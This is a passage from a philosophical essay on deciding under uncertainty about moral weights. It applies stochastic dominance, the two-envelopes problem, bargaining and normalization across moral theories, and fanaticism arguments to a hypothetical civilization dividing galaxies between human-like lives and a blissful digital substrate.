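*p* × P(*x* − *W* ≤ *G* < *x*) ≥ P(*x* − 1 ≤ *G* < *x*),

with a strict inequality for at least one *x*.

Whether this holds depends on the shape of the distribution. A Laplace distribution looks like two exponential curves back to back. If its scale is *s* units, and *s* is large, the probability density falls by a fraction of about 1/*s* with each unit further from the centre. In the lower tail, the last unit before *x* therefore contains about 1/*s* of all the probability below *x*. If *W* is much larger than *s*, the range on the left-hand side of the test contains nearly all the probability below *x*. The test then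 reduces to *p* ≥ 1/*s*, and it is easier to satisfy at levels above the centre.

With a credence of one in a million, the substrate dominates once the scale of the civilization's uncertainty about the rest of the universe exceeds about a million times the value of a reachable universe of human-like lives.

That result assumes an all-or-nothing choice. If the civilization can divide its resources, the same test allows it to give the substrate any share above a minimum, because only shares below that minimum are stochastically dominated.

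| Scale of the background, in units | Credence needed for the substrate to dominate human-like lives | Minimum share for the substrate at a credence of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^−8 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.0014% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1.4% |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 in a trillion | 100% |

The minimum shares match the best shares under an exponential limit on value, because the lower tail of a Laplace distribution shrinks exponentially. At a scale of a million, giving everything to human-like lives is irrational, but giving them 99.998% is not. The substrate has to get everything only when the scale exceeds about 72 billion. Splitting the resources therefore protects human-like lives much better here than under expected value maximization.

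Once the prize is far larger than the background's scale, increasing it further barely changes the credence required. With a scale of a million, the required credence would still be one in a million if the substrate could yield 10^24 instead of 10^12. Tarsney proves that for any background there is a probability below which no prize, however large, can make a long shot dominate a sure gain.

Tarsney also gives a smaller example, with a Laplace background that has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them exceeds 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance exceeds about 25.2%. If the option could instead save 2,000 people, its expected value would be positive above a chance of only 0.025%, but it would dominate doing nothing only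 above about 0.3%. Dominance therefore nearly agrees with expected value about ordinary risks, but leaves more freedom when the case for an option depends on a tiny chance of a huge benefit.

### Thin tails

If the background follows a normal distribution, the substrate never stochastically dominates human-like lives, however wide the distribution is. A normal tail shrinks proportionally faster the further it is from the mean, so when *x* is far enough below the mean, almost all the probability below *x* lies within one unit of it. Human-like lives are then more likely than the substrate to raise the total to *x*.

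Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 10 million units. The substrate passes the test near the middle but fails it about ten standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of a background that bad is roughly 2 in 10^23. The rule's answer can therefore depend on probabilities far smaller than the one in the worked case, even though the rule seemed to free the civilization from relying on tiny probabilities.

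However, a small departure from the normal distribution is enough to change the result. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that for any two gambles with finite means, some independent background risk makes the one with the higher mean dominate. That risk can be almost entirely normal, with only a tiny heavy-tailed part. For example, accepting a bet with an equal chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominates refusing it under a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525, even if 99% of that risk is normal.

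*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) shows that a heavy lower tail doesn't always make the gamble with the higher mean dominate. It does in the worked case, provided that the distribution is also wide and single-peaked, because the substrate's prize is so large that high levels of value cause no difficulty.

Tarsney thinks beliefs about the total value in the universe almost unavoidably have heavy tails. Thin tails would require ever greater confidence in one total over a nearly identical one, such as −18 trillion over a total one unit lower, as the totals became more extreme. Anyone who gives some credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also has a heavy-tailed distribution overall, as with moral weights.

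The earlier result that an independent background doesn't affect rankings under the exponential curve also fails if the background's tails are heavy enough. If the Laplace scale is at least as large as *B*, terrible backgrounds give every option an expected utility of minus infinity, so the curve can't rank them. A utility function bounded above and below avoids this problem, and someone who uses one has to choose the dominant option.

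### Where agreement with expected value ends

Tarsney concludes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that any reasonable decision theory must very often rank options by expected value in practice. This applies to people who cap utility, those who ignore the extreme tails of a distribution except to break ties, and permissivists, because all of them should avoid dominated options.

The book gives a rule of thumb for choosing between a sure gain and a small chance of an astronomical one. If the background has heavy tails, the long shot dominates when its probability exceeds roughly the sure gain divided by the background's interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the distribution). Below that probability, people may refuse the long shot however large the prize.

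Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, enough to save about one life through public health programmes. On an estimate Tarsney considers cautious, uncertainty about the welfare of past humans and other animals on Earth gives the background an interquartile range of around 10^14 human lives. Stochastic dominance therefore stops agreeing with expected value when probabilities fall below around one in 10^14.

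Spending the $3,500 on preventing human extinction might have a chance of between 1.4 in 10^15 and 3.5 in 10^12 of securing an astronomically valuable future. These figures combine two published estimates of what such spending achieves with a one-in-100 chance that humanity goes on to fulfil most of its potential. They fall on either side of the threshold, but Tarsney thinks this spending probably dominates. Someone else might worry about unknowingly carrying a germ that could wipe out humanity. Maximizing expected value might require them to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but stochastic dominance probably wouldn't, because the chance is too small compared with the burden.

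### Is the universe uncertain enough?

Tarsney's estimate of 10^14 lives is large for a donor but negligible for a civilization allocating galaxies. If each of the 10^22 stars in the affectable universe supported 10 billion people per century for a billion years, there would be 10^39 lives. One unit in the worked case is therefore about 10^25 times Tarsney's estimate. Uncertainty about past life on Earth can't produce a spread of a million such units, so nearly all of that spread would have to come from uncertainty about life elsewhere.

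The universe may be large enough for this. Tarsney cites an estimate that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and so at least about 170 times the size of the part Earth's civilization could affect. Its size has no known upper limit. In many models of cosmic inflation, if the whole universe shrank to the size of the Earth, the observable part would be much smaller than a grain of sand.

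But the possibility of a large universe isn't sufficient, because the test has to hold at every level of value. Its left-hand side can never exceed *p*, so the substrate fails to dominate if any range one unit wide has a probability above one in a million. Suppose the civilization gives a credence of one in 1,000 to being alone in the universe. If it is alone, the background is only Earth's own history, whose value is a minute fraction of one unit. A single range one unit wide therefore has a probability of at least one in 1,000. Human-like lives may then get everything, and none of the minimum shares in the table applies.

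The probability distribution that Tarsney uses for the size of the universe causes a similar problem. Its tail is very heavy, but much of its probability lies near the minimum size. If that minimum is the estimated 170 times the size of the affectable universe, half the probability is on sizes below about 480 times. Suppose no region elsewhere contains more value than human-like lives would give it, or more than the same amount of disvalue. Half the probability then lies within about 480 units of zero, so some one-unit range must have a probability of at least one in 2,000, which is about 500 times too high for the substrate to dominate.

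Tarsney's argument is much stronger for charitable donations than for the worked case. When the unit of value is one human life, someone who is unsure whether intelligent life exists elsewhere still has plenty of uncertainty. When the unit is a reachable universe, the civilization has to be more than 99.9999% confident that it isn't alone for the argument to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other civilizations very likely exist, which is a weaker claim than the argument requires.

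An infinite universe would make the comparison even harder. Tarsney regards this possibility as the most serious objection to the estimates of background uncertainty, since philosophers don't even agree on the basic principles for comparing infinite worlds. Expected value maximizers face the same difficulty, so it gives no reason to prefer their rule.

### Letting distant galaxies decide

Tarsney admits that it seems strange for a life-or-death choice to depend on beings whom nobody can ever affect. He replies that Methuselah's choice also depends on something he can't affect, and that this seems sensible. For someone who cares about everyone equally, it shouldn't matter whether the unknown years come from a box beside Methuselah or from lives in another galaxy.

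This reply is persuasive about distance. Dominance also avoids one fault of some limits on value, because adding a known amount to the background never changes which options dominate. Only uncertainty about the background matters, but this has another odd consequence. Suppose the substrate dominates because the background has a wide Laplace distribution, and astronomers then measure the background exactly. Whatever they find, neither option dominates any longer, and the civilization may choose human-like lives. It knew this before the measurement, yet the choice was supposedly irrational until the result arrived. Methuselah could likewise regain his freedom to choose by looking inside the box first.

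A defender can reply that new information often changes what a person should do. But here an option is forbidden while the person is ignorant and would be permitted whatever they learned, which is unusual.

### When the background depends on the same moral weights

The test assumes that background value is independent of whether the substrate works. Tarsney builds this assumption into the definition of background uncertainty. It is reasonable for Methuselah's box but much less so for moral weights, because a substrate that works here probably works in distant galaxies too.

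Take a Laplace background with a scale of 10 million units. If it is independent, a one-in-a-million credence is ten times what the substrate needs to dominate. Now suppose distant civilizations have built enough of the same substrate to add *K* units if it works, and nothing otherwise. In the lower tail, the test becomes approximately

*p* × exp(−*K*/*s*) ≥ 1/*s*.

The substrate stops dominating when *K* exceeds about 23 million units. Since a full reachable universe of working substrate is worth a trillion units, distant civilizations could produce that much with only about 460,000 galaxies' worth of resources. The substrate here would then succeed mostly in universes that were already rich, while human-like lives would also help in the poorer ones. A civilization could reasonably care about that difference and therefore choose human-like lives.

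The connection can also favour the substrate. If minds like these exist elsewhere mainly by accident and are mostly in agony, the universe is worse when the substrate can feel. *K* is then negative, and the substrate dominates more easily. So before using the test, the civilization would need to know how uncertain it is about total value, who else has built such minds, and how those minds are doing.

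The background's value depends on which view of moral weight is correct, so it also can't be treated as a fixed number of units whose distribution astronomers could estimate. A distant population of small minds might be worth almost nothing on one view and trillions of units on another. The same doubts about consciousness and well-being affect the local substrate and the distant population, so the background is not independent of the gamble. Neither Tarsney's results nor those of Pomatto and colleagues cover this kind of dependence.

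### What a planner can do with a permission

If neither option dominates, the civilization may divide its resources between them however it likes. The rule also permits a civilization to bet on the least credible substrate in a finite list of rivals. When expected values are finite, one option can dominate another only if it has the higher expected value, so dominance never rules out the option that maximizes expected value.

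However, a civilization making an all-or-nothing choice doesn't have to follow the list to the end. With an independent Laplace background, the first substrate dominates human-like lives once the background's scale reaches about a million units. The second substrate, worth 10^24 with a credence of one in a trillion, dominates the first only when the scale reaches about 10^18. Between those two scales, the civilization must reject human-like lives but can stop at the first substrate.

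Dominance is more useful when expected values are infinite, since it can rank options that would otherwise tie. If a substrate has infinite expected weight and can't produce suffering, dominance rules out giving it 1% of the resources and wasting the rest, because giving it everything has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. Similarly, Tarsney shows that a 10% chance of an infinite reward dominates a 1% chance if the outcome without the reward is the same in both cases, although both have infinite expected value. Sempere would use dominance only as a backup for cases like these, where expected values fail.

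That more modest role fits the worked case well. Both options have finite expected values, and dominance probably leaves the choice between them open. Planners who disagree about the substrate would still need another reason to choose, and a planner who favours human-like lives can't call the other side irrational.

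## Comparing moral weights across rival theories

Two planners could agree on every physical and psychological fact about the substrate and still disagree about its value. Suppose both accept that it would contain countless brief moments of bliss and nothing else. A hedonist might value it a trillion times as much as human-like lives, while someone who thinks pleasure is worthless in a life without knowledge or friendship would give it no value. Further study of the substrate wouldn't resolve this, because their disagreement is moral.

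The one-in-a-million credence in the worked case covers both moral doubts like this one and factual doubts, such as whether the hardware would feel anything. Expected value calculations treat both kinds of doubt the same way, but they average value across possibilities, which makes sense only if a unit of value means the same thing in each. Such a unit is much harder to find for rival moral theories than for rival hypotheses about hardware.

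### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a new kind of mind is equally likely to matter a thousandth as much as a human or a thousand times as much. If a human's moral weight is the unit, the new mind's expected weight is (0.001 + 1,000)/2, or about 500. If the new mind's weight is the unit, a human is equally likely to weigh 1,000 or 0.001, so the human's expected weight is also about 500, and each seems to matter about 500 times as much as the other.

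The problem takes its name from a puzzle about money. One envelope holds twice as much as another, and you pick one at random. Switching has no expected benefit, but a faulty argument seems to favor it. The argument is that the other envelope is equally likely to hold half or double your amount, which averages 1.25 times what you have. The same reasoning would then tell you to switch back. If the amounts are $10 and $20, "your amount" is $20 when switching loses and $10 when switching gains, so you are equally likely to lose or gain $10. Ackermans (2025) traces the faulty arguments for switching to three kinds of mistake: formal errors such as equivocation, ignoring uncertainty about the unit of measurement, and using an invalid decision rule. Ignoring uncertainty about the unit matters most for moral weights.

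Brian Tomasik describes a moral version on the website Reducing Suffering. One person and two elephants are about to feel a temporary pain, and somebody can spare either the person or the elephants. For the sake of the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. There is a 50% chance that moral weight is proportional to neurons and a 50% chance that every individual counts equally. Helping the elephants is then either half or twice as good as helping the person, which averages to 1.25 times as good. By the same reasoning, helping the person is on average 1.25 times as good as helping the elephants.

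Tomasik thinks this problem has a solution if the doubt is factual. Imagine someone who values only the activity of certain pleasure centres, has measured that activity in humans, and is unsure about elephants. Creating a happy human is worth 1 for certain, while creating two happy elephants is worth either 1/2 or 2, which averages 1.25, so the elephants are the better choice. The opposite calculation uses the value of the elephants as its unit, and it fails because that unit is four times larger in one case than in the other.

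If the uncertainty is about which moral theory is right, nothing fixes the size of either theory's unit. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged but can change which option has the higher average across theories. When Tomasik multiplies the numbers of the theory that counts neurons by 1,000, the human's expected value becomes 500.5 and the elephants' becomes 251. Three ways of fixing the unit give three different answers for the mind that might matter a thousandth or a thousand times as much as a human.

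| What stays fixed across the two theories | Human's expected value | New mind's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a human = 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Value of the new mind = 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Their combined value = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the unit of value can move every galaxy from one use to another, even if nobody's beliefs change. The worked case fixes the value of human-like lives at 1. Suppose the civilization fixed the substrate's value at 1 instead. Suppose also that if the extreme hypothesis is false, the substrate is worth a thousandth as much as human-like lives rather than nothing. Human-like lives are then almost certainly worth 1,000, so they get all the resources. If the substrate might be worth exactly nothing, human-like lives are infinitely valuable by this measure.

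### Human experience as the unit

Holden Karnofsky, who then directed large grants to charities, ran into this difficulty in 2018. If there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all, its expected weight is 0.5% of a human's. Helping 300,000 chickens is then better than helping 1,000 humans to the same degree. But if we measure in chickens instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so its expected weight is astronomical and helping the humans is better. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

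Michael St. Jules proposes a way to compare moral weights across theories in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. People know how bad suffering is from their own experience, and scientific discoveries don't change that. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make anyone's migraine matter less. Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain these experiences, so a person can hold the value of the experiences constant while unsure which theory is correct. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water, which doesn't change the value of water but means there is more of it than people thought.

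St. Jules credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with treating the problem as uncertainty relative to what people experience directly. Under every hypothesis, 0 is then the value of having no welfare and 1 is the human capacity for it. If someone learns that the ratio between humans and chickens is not what they thought, they change the chicken's value and keep the human's fixed. Rethink Priorities' estimates work this way, but they assume hedonism throughout. Similar theories can sometimes share a unit too. If one theory values only pleasure and another values the same pleasure for the same reasons but also values autonomy, a given pleasure can count equally in both.

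For factual doubts, this is a good solution, but it brings tail dominance back, because the worked case already uses a human unit.

St. Jules accepts that people may need more than one human unit. Someone might think that a certain pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a certain thwarted ambition, and the two-envelopes problem then arises within a single life. St. Jules proposes doing the whole calculation separately for each kind of reason, then combining the results with a method that doesn't need a common unit. Chickens get fairly high weight whichever kind of reason is given priority. If every reason that applies to a human has at least half the probability of applying to a chicken, with at least 1/100 of the force, a chicken's expected weight is at least 0.5% of a human's.

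The same test is harder for the substrate to pass. A one-in-a-million chance that it has a moral weight of a trillion is plausible enough if the unit is pleasure, but if the unit is friendship or achievement, matter that contains only bliss might have no weight at all. The civilization would still have to decide how much each unit should count.

Using a human unit also doesn't stop extreme hypotheses about how to count minds from dominating the comparison. On one such hypothesis, a brain contains vastly many overlapping conscious systems, some differing by a single neuron, and each counts separately. The number of these systems could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so even a small credence in the hypothesis could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans. St. Jules regards counting such systems as a moral question and finds it "far too fanatical" to set priorities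 by this hypothesis.

### Aliens with units of their own

An alien could make the same argument about alien experience. Imagine that a human and an alien are drifting away from their ships, and each has a colleague who can save only one of them. The human colleague knows nothing about alien brains. She gives a 25% chance that the alien has a tenth of human capacity, a 50% chance that it has the same capacity, and a 25% chance that it has ten times as much. The alien's expected weight is 3.025 humans, so she tries to save the alien. The alien colleague reasons in the same way and tries to save the human. Each concludes that the other species matters about three times as much, even though their situations are symmetrical.

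St. Jules replies that the two colleagues have different evidence, since neither knows what the other's experiences are like. They may also value slightly different things, as a hedonist and a preference utilitarian do, and people don't usually find it strange when those two disagree.

But a harder version of the objection involves only one person. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain must choose whether to help humans or aliens. She has no reason to prefer either, so a small payment could persuade her to help humans. She knows that she will soon feel something as a human. Whatever she feels, if she then uses it as her unit of value, helping aliens will seem more valuable on average, and she will pay a larger sum to switch to helping them. She can foresee this loss before she feels anything.

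One answer is that she should have had beliefs from the start about how strong human and alien experiences might be. If both follow the same distribution, and she learns that human experience is unusually strong, alien experience is probably weaker. So she can't reasonably think that the alien's is equally likely to be half or double hers whatever she discovers. With beliefs like these, she can average without a predictable loss, but she needs a scale for the strength of experience that doesn't depend on her own case. Another answer is that no human is ever in her position, because people have experiences before they theorize about welfare. This is true but less satisfying, since an artificial mind could be in that position.

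Few people could say what they would have believed about the strength of experience before having any. A civilization of biological people and digital minds would face a symmetrical version of the problem whenever it divided resources. If each group were equally unsure about the other and used its own experience as the unit of moral weight, each would recommend giving everything to the other.

### A dispute between two theories

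Now suppose that all the uncertainty in the worked case is moral. On the moderate theory, which has a credence of 99.9999%, human-like lives have a value of 1 and the substrate has a value of 0. On the extreme theory, which has a credence of one in a million, human-like lives still have a value of 1, but the substrate has a value of a trillion.

The best-known method for such disputes is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a theory, and the method averages this over all theories, weighted by credence in each. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness* (2018), William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the method only for theories whose numerical values can be compared with each other. If a universe of human-like lives is worth the same on both theories, the substrate has an expected choiceworthiness of a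 million, and the method allocates all resources to it.

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that, for a single decision, any rational method amounts to maximizing some weighted sum of the theories' values. This leaves open what the weights should be. In the worked case, the substrate gets everything once the extreme theory's weight exceeds a trillionth of the moderate theory's.

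A simple way to avoid this is to rescale every theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Tomasik calls this the zero-one rule. Human-like lives then score 1 on the moderate theory and 0 on the extreme one, and the substrate scores the reverse. Human-like lives have an expected score of 0.999999 and the substrate has 0.000001, so the substrate gets nothing. Whenever two theories rank two options in opposite ways, the rule follows the theory with the higher credence, however high the stakes are under the other theory.

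Bargaining gives an answer between these extremes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat theories as negotiators. They measure how much each theory gains compared with what would happen if the negotiators failed to agree, raise each gain to the power of that theory's credence, and choose the outcome with the highest product. This is a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Suppose that failing to agree means the worst available outcome by each theory's own lights. If the substrate gets a share *x*, the moderate theory gains 1 − *x* and the extreme theory gains *x* times nearly a trillion. The product is largest when

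(1 − *x*)^0.999999 × *x*^0.000001

is largest, because the trillion only multiplies every product by the same constant. The best share is exactly the credence, one in a million, which is about 20,000 of the affectable universe's 20 billion galaxies.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related approach that divides a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each, then allows trades on behalf of the theories. For two linear theories with nothing to trade, the result is the same.

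Bargaining removes several problems that expected value had in the worked case. A small change in credence produces a small change in the allocation. The list of rival substrates has little effect, because the second substrate's theory gets one part in a trillion, the third's gets one part in 10^18, and an endless list gets barely more than the first alone. Splitting a theory into identical copies changes nothing, since the copies share its credence. Splitting does matter under the rule of always following the theory with the highest credence, because if philosophers divided the moderate theory into two million equally plausible versions, the extreme theory would have the highest credence.

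But the outcome depends on what would happen if the theories failed to agree, and observation can't settle that because theories don't really negotiate. If failure would leave the universe empty, the substrate's share is still almost exactly one in a million. If human-like lives would get everything by default, no deal could be better by the moderate theory's standards, so the substrate gets nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

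Bargaining is also unsuitable for factual doubts. Suppose we give a credence of one in a million to a third theory, on which the substrate's simple experiences are a trillion times as bad as human-like lives are good. Under expected value, the two extreme theories would cancel out. Under bargaining, the new theory favors the same allocation as the moderate theory, and the original extreme theory keeps its share of one in a million. That may be fair to rival moral views, but it would be reckless if the doubt were whether the hardware would feel bliss or agony, because the civilization would fill 20,000 galaxies with something as likely to be terrible as wonderful.

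A different approach keeps a common scale but ignores outlying theories. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that expected choiceworthiness lets a theory with any credence above zero determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. They suggest ordering theories by the value they assign to an option and dropping a fixed fraction of credence from each end before averaging, or using the median value instead. Dropping one in a million or more from each end removes the extreme theory, and human-like lives get all the resources, as they do under the median. But the median ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, so it would give no weight to a 49% chance that a plan is monstrous.

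### Equal say and what it costs

The zero-one rule also has odd implications in ordinary life. Tomasik notes that someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals on Earth would probably have to act selfishly, because one person can move their own welfare much further along its range than the welfare of all animals. The rule can also make a theory's weight depend on how large we think the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anyone who rescaled theories by their best and worst possible futures would then have had to cut the weight of unbounded theories, which put no limit on value, to less than a billionth of what it was. They think it absurd that discovering a larger universe should make such theories irrelevant.

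Variance normalization is a subtler method meant to give theories equal influence. It rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. The variance can cover only the options in one decision or a fixed distribution of possible outcomes. If it covers only the two options in the worked case, the result is the same as under the zero-one rule, and the substrate gets nothing.

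A longer list of options can reverse this. Suppose the civilization measures the spread over *N* equally weighted uses of the universe. The moderate theory assigns a value of 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest, so its standard deviation is 1/2. The extreme theory assigns a trillion to the substrate and no more than 1 to everything else, so its standard deviation is about a trillion divided by √*N*. Moving from human-like lives to the substrate then loses 2 standard deviations on the moderate theory and gains about √*N* on the extreme one. At a credence of one in a million in the extreme theory, the substrate receives all the resources once *N* exceeds about 4 trillion. If the extreme theory assigned a trillion to one use in a thousand, the gain would be only about 32 standard deviations, and human-like lives would still receive all the resources. The allocation therefore depends on how rare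 the highly valued uses are under the extreme theory, not on whether each is worth a trillion or 10^24.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use three utilitarian views, each held with a credence of one third, to show how much the method can matter. One view puts no limit on value in either direction, one limits both goods and bads, and one limits only goods. The table gives the value of four futures under each view.

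| Future | No limit | Limit on both | Limit on goods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safety-focused plan has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The calculation below treats dystopia as the worst feasible future. Scores are comparable only within a row.

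| What the views agree on | Safety-focused plan | Upside-focused plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of similar views has in common | 167 | 1,667 |

In the top row, a 10% chance of dystopia is far worse than extinction on the view that limits only goods. The bottom row compares the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view that limits only goods treat bads the same way, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. The best future should be equally good on the two views that limit goods. Both conditions hold only if all the numbers for the unlimited view are multiplied by 10,000, and the upside-focused plan then scores about ten times as high. Under variance normalization, MacAskill and Moorhouse find the two plans nearly equal, with the safety-focused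 one slightly ahead.

They avoid firm conclusions but suggest that the more plausible methods give unbounded views the greater influence when every option is better than extinction. The pairwise method seems the most reasonable of the three in the table because it uses what the theories have in common. It also gives the extreme theory in the worked case all the influence it needs, since both theories assign value to human-like lives and could assign them the same value.

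Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalization does not solve fanaticism because it makes people insensitive to what is at stake. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should spend far more on charity than on bowling. But normalization gives the two views equal influence, even though hardly anything is at stake according to Dudeism. The same complaint applies to bargaining, where the extreme theory gets the same 20,000 galaxies whether it assigns the substrate a moral weight of a trillion or 1.01.

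If theories do share a scale, Baker thinks fanaticism is even harder to avoid, because any theory then has amplified versions that make the same recommendations for the same reasons, but on which everything matters, say, a trillion times more. Nobody can use evidence or argument to distinguish a theory from its amplified versions, so nobody knows that they are all false. In the worked case, a one-in-a-million credence in a version of the moderate theory amplified a trillionfold would match the substrate. An amplified version of the extreme theory could then outweigh both, so the allocation would depend on how much credence each amplified version gets.

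Methods that avoid comparisons also have trouble over a series of choices. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following the theory with the highest credence can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. Variance normalization has the same fault. Suppose a civilization leans slightly towards the moderate theory and makes a choice that gains 1 unit on that theory and loses 10 on the extreme one. New arguments then make it lean slightly towards the extreme theory, and it makes a choice that gains 1 unit on that theory and loses 10 on the moderate one. Together, the two choices lose 9 units on each theory. Variance normalization would lead to both choices because, with only two options each time, it gives the theories an equal say and the one with slightly higher credence decides.

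### Does any credence in fanaticism win?

Someone who rejects fanaticism but isn't certain of it faces another version of the problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that such a person should still behave mostly as a fanatic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that value has an upper limit, and compare three offers:

- **A** gives 50,000 units of value if there is a limit.
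- **B** gives 10 billion units if there is no limit.
- **C** gives a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if there is no limit.

B seems better than A, since it offers far more at the same odds. C is better than B according to the only view on which either yields anything, assuming this view maximizes expected value. By transitivity, C is better than A. A lower credence in fanaticism makes no difference, because an infinite prize can make up for it. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to views that ignore small probabilities.

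A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that the argument treats value as countable on a single scale, like apples. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument requires only the judgment that some outcome on one view matters more than some outcome on another, not a general scale.

That judgment raises the two-envelopes problem again. If one happy life is the unit on both views, B clearly beats A. If the unit is the distance from an empty universe to the best possible one, A wins, because it covers some fraction of that distance while B covers a vanishing fraction of an infinite one. Using a happy life as the unit is fair when arguing against someone who thinks the first happy life has the same value for the same reasons on both views, and who introduced a limit on value only to avoid strange bets. It is less compelling against someone whose limit comes from a different idea of what is valuable,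 such as variety.

If human-like lives are the unit, the argument settles the worked case. A 1% credence in unlimited value was already enough to give the substrate all the resources, and in an all-or-nothing choice a credence of about one in a million would suffice.

People who ignore small probabilities can also reply by applying their rule to the offers themselves. A one-in-a-googol chance falls below every threshold anyone has seriously proposed, even if the prize is infinite. A critic could answer that these people should also be unsure about their rule. Baker raises this difficulty for people who average theories with a bounded utility function. They should doubt whether a bound is right, and infinitely more is at stake according to the unbounded rule.

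But they would have to give in only if they also averaged over decision rules, which is the method they were already questioning. Baker says that no accepted theory covers this kind of uncertainty, and mentions the view that people ought to follow the correct decision theory, whether or not they know which one it is. That view stops the regress but doesn't help a civilization trying to find out what to do. Accepting the wager would also be difficult, because in Baker's view it would make the study of high-stakes theories a top priority and lead people out of philosophy "into comparative religion and mysticism".

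### Dividing the galaxies 99.99% to 0.01%

Nobody has to settle these disputes to accept Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They recommend such a split because it hedges against moral error, respects different moral views, and is politically practical. They also want any consensus to include measures against the efficient production of misery, since humanity can thrive without superhumanly bad lives.

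The human share would be about 2 million galaxies. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly additional galaxies stop adding much value under the human-centred view. The table uses the exponential curve from the discussion of upper limits.

| Galaxies that take the view 63% of the way to its limit | Value of 2 million galaxies, compared with having all 20 billion |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | almost 100% |
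| 2 million | 63% |
| 200 million | 1% |
| 20 billion | 0.016% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the human share may be at least 90% as good as having everything. For that to be true, the figure in the left-hand column must be below about 870,000 galaxies, and most people's concern for humanity probably levels off well before that. Under the moderate theory in the worked case, value doesn't level off at all, so the compromise would be only 0.01% as good as the theory's best outcome, even though the civilization is 99.9999% confident in that theory.

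Bargaining is equally sensitive to this. When the moderate theory is linear, the substrate gets a millionth of the galaxies. Suppose instead that value under the moderate theory approaches a limit, and that about 76,000 galaxies are enough to reach 63% of it. At the same credences, the Nash solution gives human-like lives 0.01% of the galaxies and the substrate 99.99%, the same split as Shulman and Bostrom's. The moderate theory has nearly all the bargaining power, but the other galaxies would add almost no value by its measure.

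In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same opportunity for trade between groups of people. If those with common-sense values got the Milky Way and total utilitarians got every other accessible galaxy, both groups would have a future close to the best they could hope for. But real groups can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless animal lovers hand over resources. If even a small fraction of resources went into carrying out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of what trade had gained.

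The human share would also need protection from a digital population that vastly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that they consent.

Compromise is much harder between two views whose supporters both want as many galaxies as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two people who both value worship but serve different gods, since no single act of worship satisfies both. Sometimes a hybrid is possible, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which physical structures produce the most happiness and which experiences are best, and the most efficient arrangement for one could be nearly worthless to the other.

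Agreeing on the human share does not settle how to divide the rest among rival substrates. Suppose everyone agrees to reserve 2 million galaxies for people, and only two substrates compete for the other 19.998 billion. The first has a moral weight of a trillion at a credence of one in a million, and the second has a weight of 10^24 at one in a trillion. With human-like lives as the common unit, maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives all the remaining galaxies to the second. The zero-one rule gives them all to the first. Bargaining gives the first 99.9999% and the second about 20,000 galaxies.
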